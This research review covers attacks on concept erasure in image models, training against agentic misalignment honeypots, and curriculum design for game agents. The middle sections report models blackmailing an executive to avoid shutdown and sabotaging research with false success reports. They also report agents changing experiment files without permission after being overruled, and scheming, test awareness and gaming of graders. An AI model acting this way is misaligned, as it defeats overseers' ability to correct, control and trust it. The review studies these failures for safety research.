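| AdvUnlearn | Mined embeddings | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
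| TEA | 50 prompts with anchors | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

TEA matched the mined method in a fraction of the computing time, and its images fit their prompts better. The difference in attack success is too small to mean much, and AdvUnlearn did better on one of the three attack sets.

These attack prompts were the same for every method, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk adapts to the model under test. It had succeeded against AdvUnlearn 21% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Farashah and colleagues also ran attacks with full access to each model, and these succeeded least often against TEA of the methods they compared. When they erased ten celebrities instead of nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4% of the time against TEA, 6% against AdvUnlearn, 76% against UCE and 92% against ESD. The difference between TEA and AdvUnlearn is one picture out of the 50 tested.

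In the celebrity experiment, a picture counts as a success for the defence if a detector cannot recognize the celebrity, even if the picture has no face in it. The attack rate therefore does not show whether a defence also removes faces. After AdvUnlearn erased one celebrity, only 70.8% of the pictures that should have shown her contained a detectable face. For TEA the figure was at least 96.8%, whether it erased one celebrity, five or ten. TEA also preserved more of the celebrities it was not meant to erase.

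Some of TEA's results clearly show transfer. Most of the training prompts are about women, yet the method removed male nudity about as well as female nudity. On 4,703 prompts written by real users, it removed more than 99% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet had detected in the original model's pictures.

The exact wording of the anchors mattered little. Most of the original anchors mention clothing, so the researchers tried a second set in which they only deleted the word for nudity, turning "naked woman standing at the beach" into "woman standing at the beach". Average attack success rose from 1.1% to 2.5%. The researchers suspect that some of the new anchors, such as a woman taking a bath, were too close to nudity to be good examples of safe prompts. This experiment changed the anchors but kept the same 50 concept prompts, so it does not show how many concept prompts the method needs.

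### What the risk bound guarantees

Farashah and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how often the erased model draws the concept. Let R_c be the probability that it does so on a random concept prompt, and R_a the probability on a random anchor. Then

R_c ≤ R_a + d/2.

The distance d measures how well classifiers in a given class can separate concept prompts from anchors by their embeddings. It is twice the largest difference, over all classifiers in the class, between the share of concept prompts a classifier flags and the share of anchors it flags.

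Suppose the model generates nudity for 1% of anchors, and the best classifier flags 60% of concept prompts and 50% of anchors. The model then generates nudity for at most 11% of concept prompts, which is the 1% for anchors plus the 10-point difference between the classifier's two rates.

1. Training does not change the picture network, so each embedding z has a fixed probability h(z) of producing the concept.
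2. For any cutoff t, the rule "flag z if h(z) is above t" is one of the classifiers. The shares of concept prompts and anchors above the cutoff therefore differ by at most d/2.
3. The average of h over a group equals the share of the group above t, averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1. So the two groups' averages, R_c and R_a, also differ by at most d/2.

TEA's loss has two parts, one for each term. One part rewards fooling the classifier, which is meant to reduce d, and the other keeps the anchors' embeddings in place, which keeps R_a low.

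The bound covers the population of concept prompts that the training prompts come from, but not an optimized string that belongs to neither group, so it cannot by itself explain why TEA resists attacks. Here d is the distance between the dangerous and safe prompts in the training set, whereas in the similar bound that Wang, Qin and colleagues used for refusal training, it was the distance from the training prompts to new attacks.

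The distance d is also hard to measure, because the class of classifiers has to include every cutoff on h, and h depends on the entire picture network. The researchers estimated d with a simple linear classifier, which can miss differences that the picture network would still respond to. By that estimate, TEA made concept prompts and anchors harder to separate in every encoder layer above the input, with the largest effect in the last layers. Concept prompts remained almost perfectly separable from unrelated captions, so the encoder had not made all prompts alike.

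### The trained component can matter more than the prompts

TEA trains on fifty prompts, AdvUnlearn on mined embeddings and ESD on the concept's name. They also differ in which component they train: ESD trains the U-Net, while TEA and AdvUnlearn train the text encoder. When Zhang and colleagues applied ESD to the text encoder instead, still using only the concept's name, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 73.2% to 3.5%. Image quality was very poor, with an FID of 59.1, but the training input had not changed, so it can't explain the gain in robustness.

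AdvUnlearn on the text encoder reached 21.1% with an FID of 19.3. Unlike that version of ESD, it trains on mined embeddings and uses retained prompts to protect quality. The retained prompts may be the main reason the text encoder was usable. How much the mining contributed can't be determined from these figures, because they don't include a version that trains on the name with the same retained prompts.

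Training the text encoder does not guarantee a robust model. Safe-CLIP trains it too, yet 56% of the attacks in tests by Farashah and colleagues still succeeded. TRCE has a second stage that trains parts of the U-Net on the same kind of concept prompts. This stage cut the success rate of optimized prompts from 9.8% to 1.3% with hardly any change in picture quality, and the gain came from what the model learned to do with the training prompts.

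The experiments that vary the inputs within one method are therefore better evidence than the rankings between methods. They support using up to about 20 synonyms and 15 sentence contexts in TRCE, and they show that mining embeddings in the U-Net gains robustness largely by sacrificing picture quality. None of them compares a broad set of prompts with mined embeddings under the same loss, in the same component and with the same retained prompts. TEA would be convenient for this comparison, because a training run takes seconds and a developer could replace its 50 prompts with the concept's name alone or with 50 mined embeddings.

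## Training agents on scenarios close to the test or far from it

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by sending emails or running code. It can do harm without being asked, so a whole situation may trigger the harm, rather than a particular cue or phrase. When an agent misbehaves in a test, its developers can train it on many similar situations, or on material that looks different but calls for the same judgement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried both on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025.

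### Bait in a fictional company

The test grew out of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a study of how models behave when a harmful act would serve their goals. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to expose him. Every leading model Anthropic tested in these scenarios, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was surprisingly likely to resort to blackmail, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report that accompanied a later model. Anthropic had seen nothing comparable from Claude in real use.

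Anthropic later added scenarios that tempt the model to sabotage a rival AI's research or to frame a user for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model does what the scenario tempts it to do. Kutasov and colleagues average this rate over the three kinds of scenario, and for Sonnet 4 the average was 22%.

### A gap in the safety data

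Kutasov and colleagues considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, training for other abilities had taught it, or safety training had left a gap. They think the gap is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data was ordinary conversation without tool use. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. The same kind of gap appeared with the harmful request in Base64, where the model had an ability that its safety training did not cover.

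They suggest that in such a gap the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction, and continues the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story. Two results fit this explanation. In the research sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, it misbehaved less often in the honeypot scenarios, although the stories were not written to target blackmail or the other behaviours those scenarios test.

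The case against the other two explanations is weaker. The researchers point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without their new data. But that run used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for coding or other skills had caused the problem.

### Training on near copies of the test

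Training on scenarios much like the test lowered Sonnet 4's misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected responses, used a language model to discard any that took the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens.

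They then changed the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt during generation and removing them before training, much as Wang and colleagues did with their guidelines for refusal training. The most effective instructions told the model to think about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. With these responses, the rate fell to about 3%. Datasets cut to 8,000 examples each gave similar results, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

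Both kinds of response reject the bait, but they differ in how much they say about why. In one response written without the instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats discusses at length the danger that a rival system poses to the boats, then rules out sabotage in a sentence. In one written with them, an AI considers that changing performance data would falsify records and break its own commitment to openness. It decides to finish its assigned work and object to the unfair comparison through proper channels. (This is text that the user can see. The models had no hidden reasoning in these experiments.)

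Increasing the training set to about 85 million tokens cut the rate to about 1%. The researchers still thought this a poor way to train, because they regard the test as a sample of a much wider problem. Training on near copies of the test can fix the behaviour there without fixing it elsewhere, and it makes the test less useful for detecting whether the wider problem remains.

### Advice to people with dilemmas

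In each example in the distant training set, a user asks for advice when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The examples contain no agents and no bait for the AI. In one, the person responsible for a power grid's computer security wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps by itself while people approve the large ones.

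Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the misalignment rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of near copies. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader audit, in which another model probes for bad behaviour in many simulated settings. It scored better than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of near copies.

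These examples are distant from the test more in form than in content. The researchers started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, the model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest. Claude then listed relevant principles from its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and wrote scenarios to test each one. The advice set is therefore not strictly coverage training, because the researchers chose its subjects with a known failure in mind.

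### How much of the effect came from the prompts?

Claude also rewrote each user prompt to make it more realistic. It drafted each response under instructions to follow the constitution, then revised it with reference to the relevant passage. Leaving out the prompt revision raised the misalignment rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, while leaving out the response revision raised it to 19%, just below the untreated model's 22%.

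Arranging the results by prompt and response shows which comparisons are missing.

| Responses | Near copies of the test (about 30 million tokens) | Advice to users (3 million tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary responses that reject the bait | 15% | Not reported |
| Responses written under added instructions about values | 3% | 19% |
| The same, then rewritten to fit the constitution | Not reported | About 1% |

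In the middle row, where the responses were treated in roughly similar ways, the near copies did far better than the advice. The near copies also had ten times as much text and somewhat different instructions, so this is not a fair test of the prompts either. But moving the prompts away from the test cannot by itself explain the improvement, because the advice prompts achieved little until Claude rewrote the responses.

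The efficiency figure has the same problem. Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice data as 28 times as efficient, but they compare rewritten responses with unrewritten ones. Three million tokens of near copies with rewritten responses might have done just as well on the honeypots. The better audit score could also be at least partly due to the rewriting.

Training prompts do not have to resemble the situation in which the model failed, provided that the responses explain the right choice well enough. Developers can therefore keep the test scenarios out of training and continue to use them for evaluation. A direct comparison would train one model on prompts close to the test and another on prompts far from it, with equally careful responses and the same number of tokens, then run the broader audit on both.

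### Tools that nobody uses

Another of their experiments comes closer to changing only the inputs. It used reinforcement learning, so there were no prepared answers to differ between conditions. It started from chat environments on many subjects, most of which had a harmful request or a jailbreak in the user's message and a short system prompt or none.

Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' messages unchanged but added definitions of tools the model could call, though no task needed them, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. A person was still talking to the model in every case, so the environments remained quite unlike the honeypots.

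Models trained partly on these altered environments improved faster on the honeypots. The effect was small but statistically significant, though the paper's opening summary calls it substantial. It suggests that part of the gap was superficial, in that the model had learned to behave safely in plain chats and the mere presence of tools made a prompt look unlike one. However, the tools and the system prompts changed together, so a developer can't tell from this experiment which to add first.

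This is modest support for coverage, specifically for varying the format of existing prompts, which takes much less work than inventing new ones.

### Explaining rules that the examples leave out

Training on one-turn chats has also made open models behave better as agents, though by very different amounts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on one-turn chats that followed a written specification and included the reasoning behind each answer. They tested the models as email agents facing replacement. Misalignment fell from 68% to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 14% in Qwen3-32B.

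The rates fell to 5% and 7% when the researchers first trained the models on documents that discussed the specification and then fine-tuned them on chats. Neither stage alone came close to these rates. Training on documents and then on chats without reasoning still did better than training only on chats with reasoning. But with enough chats that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate fell almost to zero with or without the documents, so the documents may partly substitute for more examples.

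Li and colleagues also tested what the specification should contain, a choice much like that between broader inputs and better responses. They started from five rules and either split each into many narrower ones or explained the values behind it, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions improved the models' behaviour, but explanations did more to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with narrower rules.

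Documents are a less reliable way to teach behaviour that no example demonstrates. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages under a seven-rule charter. The models were trained on documents about all seven rules, then fine-tuned on demonstrations of five. They learned those five fully, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone follow them.

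The effect of the documents was also easy to undo. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 choices in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the difference.

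OpenAI had less success with narrower documents. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, it trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in fictional scenarios, and another on as many about AIs that chose badly. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. On tests of agents, the two were indistinguishable from each other and from a model trained on neither set. Neither model had safety training afterwards, whereas Kutasov and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that documents helped most when combined with it. The documents also told stories about particular choices rather than setting out principles the model could apply elsewhere.

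### A released model that trained near the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near copies of the honeypots. When Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from the test suite itself, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice.

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in situations far from its training data much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. We would expect this if training on scenarios close to the test mainly improves behaviour on the test. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the models also differ in size and many other ways.

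Sonnet 4.5's output also referred to being tested more often than that of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines new models, found such references in 16.6% of its runs with an early version of Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1.

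A model may behave better because it expects a test. In the original study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Training on near copies of a test makes this more likely, because two different lessons would each produce the right response on every training example. The model can learn not to blackmail anyone, or it can learn to recognise scenarios with an executive, a secret and a looming shutdown, and be careful in those.

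Anthropic does not know exactly where the awareness came from, but expects it is related to the added training on behaviours similar to those in the tests. During training, such remarks appeared mostly in environments about high-stakes decisions by agents. The researchers also compared the model's activations early and late in this stage of training. On prompts very similar to the near copies, one of the patterns that grew most was associated with fake or suspicious content.

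Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's activation patterns related to recognising tests increased its misaligned behaviour. The most common change was that it went along with harmful instructions. Even under the most effective suppression, it behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and usually better. So awareness of being tested explains some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over the earlier models, but apparently not all of it. The researcher Alexa Pan also concludes that this awareness makes the model look better in alignment tests than it otherwise would.

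For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic stopped relying on the honeypots as a measure. In the system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company omits the full results because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests. The suite consists of many variants of three stories, and Anthropic assumed that the model recognised them even when it did not say so.

### Training against one kind of secrecy

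OpenAI and Apollo Research also trained on a narrow set of situations, but tested on situations much further from those used in training. They studied covert action, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They used it as a measurable stand-in for scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another goal.

The method teaches a model to read a short specification and reason about it before acting. The specification forbids covert action and strategic deception, and requires the model to report violations. If the model cannot comply, it must refuse and raise the problem with people. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the training environments covered one type of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules when there is an incentive to do so.

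The held-out tests were 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built them independently so that they would not resemble the training environments by accident, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The behaviours tested include sabotage, cheating on tasks and deliberate underperformance, in settings from software projects to strategic games.

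| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer on kinds of behaviour that the training had left out. This is some of the best evidence that a narrow set of inputs can produce broad transfer. As with the advice data, the responses applied general principles to particular cases. But these figures compare trained models with untreated ones, so they don't show whether the environments or the reasoning about the specification contributed more to the drop, or whether a wider range of environments would have worked better.

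Mentions of being tested also became more common, and they affect behaviour. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove the idea that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted that idea.

If both rates cover the same tests, the table puts a rough limit on how much of the improvement test awareness could explain. Even if every response in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, its covert rate would be 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9%, still well below the 13% before training. The same sum for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7%. The awareness that the models expressed therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, though awareness missing from their written reasoning, which the table doesn't measure, could explain more of it.

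The gain was smaller on conversations closer to real use. OpenAI has a separate deception test that represents ordinary ChatGPT traffic, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it has not. The deception rate on this test fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction of a little more than half, compared with a reduction of about 97% on the held-out evaluations. OpenAI suggests that awareness of being tested may explain some of the difference. However, the two tests measure deception differently, and a false claim of success may have less in common with the training environments than the researchers' own scenarios do.

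Apollo Research also describes two checks on how durable the training is. In one, the researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor before anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, although a determined search still found cases where the model acted on it. In the other, they trained o4-mini on skills such as coding after anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and it began to treat the specification a little more as advice than as a set of rules.

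### Awareness without any safety data

Models can also develop this awareness without training on near copies of a test. During one stretch of o3's capabilities training, which included no safety data, the share of responses in alignment tests that mentioned being tested on alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI examined this more closely in March 2026 and found a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task, beyond what the scenario itself describes.

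Alignment training did not reliably remove the model's habit of reasoning about graders. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of responses with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of that stretch and release. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the share fell in the second test because the model had stopped reasoning about graders or because it had only stopped writing those thoughts down.

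This limits what anyone can learn from counting remarks about tests. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that in Apollo's assessment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made such remarks in 43% of samples, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16%. The newer model may be less aware of being tested, or may mention it less often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

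Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, try to get around the problem by changing what a model believes. They aim to distinguish a model that behaves well because it is aligned from one that does whatever it thinks its grader rewards. They find that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases this reward-seeking.

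### New scenarios for newer models

Anthropic has used the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* in every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Those models no longer blackmail in the original scenarios, so a more informative test puts them in situations that nobody had in mind during training. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for such situations and ran one 20 times on each of 12 models. In this scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Its superiors have overruled it, and the experiment is about to start.

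Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, for instance by replacing a key file with zeros and reporting success. None of the five Claude models acted covertly, but in 39 of their 100 runs they put the experiment on hold or changed its files without permission, and told the team. The rate of these open interventions ranged from 2 in 20 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6.

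The Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test at most twice in 20 runs, so stated awareness is unlikely to explain why they were open about what they did. GPT-5.5 and most of the other models were just as open, so this openness is weak evidence for an effect of Claude's training, which stresses honesty and working through proper channels. The rates are also a poor guide to which model is safest, because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran no Claude model older than Opus 4.5, so it is unclear whether the newer training made these interventions rarer.

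## Choosing training levels for game-playing agents

Simple computer games are a good place to study which training situations produce behaviour that works in new ones, because a researcher can calculate the best possible score for a level and control how often each kind of level appears. A developer testing a language-model agent usually can't calculate the best possible score for a scenario, and doesn't know how often similar scenarios will come up in real use. Curriculum research mainly studies which situations to train on, but it also studies the order in which an agent should meet them.

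In this research, a level is one complete setting of the game, such as a maze with particular walls, a starting point and a goal. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its moves, and its return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting slightly less. Domain randomization trains the agent on levels sampled at random from a fixed generator, so it is a form of coverage training. The main alternative selects levels by regret,

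G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V(π; θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. If the best policy would earn 0.9 on a maze and the agent earns 0.3, its regret is 0.6. Training on high-regret levels is mined training in which a failure counts only if the agent could have done better.

### Two goals that usually agree

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared the two approaches on goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training levels, so a mouse that has learned to run to the corner gets almost as much reward as one that has learned to find cheese. Running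 to the corner is a proxy goal. The rare levels with the cheese somewhere else are called distinguishing levels, because the two goals require different behaviour only in those levels.

The paper proves two theorems for games in which the policy can see the whole level. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and that a larger share β of the levels after training are. Suppose also that pursuing the proxy goal on a distinguishing level can lower the return by more than C.

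1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal afterwards, and then falls more than βC short of the best return. On ordinary levels this policy is as good as any other. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α.
2. If a policy's regret on the worst possible mix of levels is within ε of the minimum, the policy falls at most ε short of the best return on every mix. The reason is that some policy plays every level perfectly, so the minimum is zero. The first policy's regret is therefore at most ε on any mix, including the one it meets after training.

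The second theorem describes minimax regret, in which the agent minimizes its regret while an adversary chooses levels to maximize it.

The first theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization can happen when training maximizes average return. The second requires regret below ε on every mix of levels, which is far harder to achieve than losing at most ε on average. The theorems also assume that the reward is correct on the rare levels, but a developer who has not thought about such cases may well have got it wrong there.

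### One level in a thousand

Suppose one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, and the mouse always runs to the corner. Apart from the small penalty for taking longer, it earns a reward of 1 on 999 levels and 0 on the other, an average of 0.999. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on batches of 256 levels. With random sampling, about 77% of batches (0.999²⁵⁶) would contain no distinguishing level, and so would give the mouse no reason to stop running to the corner.

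Now suppose that a sampler scores 4,000 random levels and picks among them in proportion to regret. About 4 are distinguishing, each with a regret of 1. On the other 3,996 the mouse makes only small mistakes, with an average regret of 0.02. The chance that a pick is distinguishing is then

4 × 1 / (4 × 1 + 3,996 × 0.02) ≈ 4.8%.

A batch of 256 now contains about 12 distinguishing levels, compared with one such level in every four batches under random sampling. As the mouse learns to look for the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and the sampler picks them less often.

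The sampler has to find the 4 distinguishing levels before it can give them more weight. If such levels were one in a million, a random draw of 4,000 would probably contain none, and weighting by regret would not help.

### Cheese, dishes and keys

The experiments used three games on a 13-by-13 grid. The first was the cheese-in-the-corner game. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

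Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay (PLR) samples random levels, stores those with the highest regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions with high regret. They tried each regret-based method with the exact best return, which they could compute for these mazes, and with an estimate based on the highest return the agent had earned on the level. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

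Domain randomization misgeneralized in the corner and key games until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels, but in the dish game 1% was enough. In the corner game, every regret-based method generalized correctly at 1%, and some did so with a smaller share. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also have to play levels to score them. But extra time did not help domain randomization much. In the dish game, the researchers used it to train agents for 1.5 billion steps, 7.5 times as long as usual. The agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when one level in a thousand was distinguishing, but when distinguishing levels were rarer, they still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

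The size of the regret-based methods' advantage over domain randomization depends on how easy the proxy goal is to learn. In the dish game, the mouse's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra copies of the dish's position made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but had little effect on those trained with regret-based methods.

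In another variation, which tests transfer more directly, the researchers restricted the distinguishing training levels to ones with the cheese in a region near the corner, then tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. In some cases the regret-based methods still produced a mouse that went to the cheese. Domain randomization did badly regardless of the region's size.

The regret-based methods also failed in some conditions, and all of them did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy and vary distinguishing levels but could not turn an ordinary level into one. When the researchers let it move the cheese anywhere, it prevented misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original training set. This fix requires the developer to think of letting the search change the feature that matters.

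The clearest failure was in the key game, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. A mouse rarely earns a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the highest return so far was a poor estimate of the highest possible return. The estimated regret of the distinguishing levels was therefore too low, and ACCEL seems to have made the error worse by multiplying high-scoring levels.

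### Impossible levels

An adversary that minimizes return can easily succeed by making the level impossible. This is a drawback of picking the levels with the lowest return, although doing so looks like a simpler way to train on failures than calculating regret.

In the corner game, walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of ordinary levels, which would be about 720 of the 4,000 levels in the example. The mouse earns nothing on these impossible levels or on the 4 distinguishing levels. A sampler that minimizes return would be equally likely to pick any of these levels, so it would pick an impossible one more than 99% of the time. Regret separates the two groups because it is 0 on an impossible level, where no policy could do better, and 1 on a distinguishing level.

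Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried versions of their methods that chose levels to minimize the agent's return. Impossible levels made up about 80% of the stored levels in most conditions, and the agents performed badly even on ordinary levels. MAX training of image classifiers carries a similar risk when one attack is too strong for any classifier to resist.

The idea of generating levels by regret comes from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, trains three models together. An adversary builds a maze by placing the walls, the start and the goal. The protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants, and a second agent, the antagonist, both try to solve it. The estimated regret is

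(the antagonist's best return) − (the protagonist's average return).

The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. If the maze is impossible, neither agent gets any reward, so the adversary scores zero. To score well, it has to build a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. When faster solutions get a higher reward, the adversary scores highest by building the easiest such maze. The mazes therefore start simple and get harder as the protagonist improves.

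Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomization in none. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. These success rates are low and come from five training runs per method. Randomly placed walls hardly ever form long corridors, so the agents trained with domain randomization had had almost no practice with them.

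### Estimating the best possible return

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist plays. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is zero, even if the maze has a solution. A more direct way to estimate regret is to train a new policy on each level until it plays well. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer with a fixed computing budget can score fewer levels if the estimates are more accurate.

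Estimates that take less computation often fail to track regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common ones in a game where a simulated robot steers around obstacles. One takes the best return so far and subtracts the return the agent predicts. The other averages the amounts by which the agent does better than it predicted. Neither reliably identified levels that the agent could solve only some of the time, so much of the training went into levels it had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent predicted poorly because it could sense so little of its surroundings. This may be why the estimate in the mouse experiments worked better in two of the three games, since it used the agent's actual returns and the mouse could see the whole maze.

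Training worked well when Rutherford and colleagues ranked levels by the agent's failure rate and left out unsolvable ones, so regret itself was not the problem. Including the unsolvable levels made training work badly because they had the highest failure rate.

Their own method avoids estimating the best return. It ranks levels by learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. Learnability is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. Across four games, agents trained this way did better on their worst solvable levels than agents trained with domain randomization or the usual regret estimates.

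Learnability has a weakness against goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so p is zero on those levels and they score no higher than impossible ones. The refusal experiment that dropped prompts on which the model always failed had the same weakness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested learnability on goal misgeneralization.

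A related experiment suggests that the weakness matters. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to a maze game. In most random levels the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. Agents trained on levels chosen by learnability did poorly on test mazes that required the key, and agents trained using PLR with either of the common regret estimates did extremely poorly.

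The new regret estimate uses what happens during a single attempt at a level. Suppose that the agent's expected return is 0.2 at the start and rises to 0.7 after it happens to pick up the key. If the game involves no chance, a better policy could have fetched the key on purpose and earned at least 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.5. This holds even if the agent then fails. With this estimate, PLR went from one of the worst existing methods to the best of them.

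A generator that built each maze while the agent explored it performed even better. Its advantage grew in larger mazes, where random sampling rarely produces a level that requires the key, but training took about four times as long. The estimate also depends on the agent's predictions, which can be too high on impossible levels. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, although this rule can exclude the most informative levels.

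Other researchers are still trying to estimate regret more accurately. *TRACED* (2025) adds a correction for errors in predicting the effects of the agent's actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge, partly because it can lead a generator to favour levels on which the agent does badly by chance.

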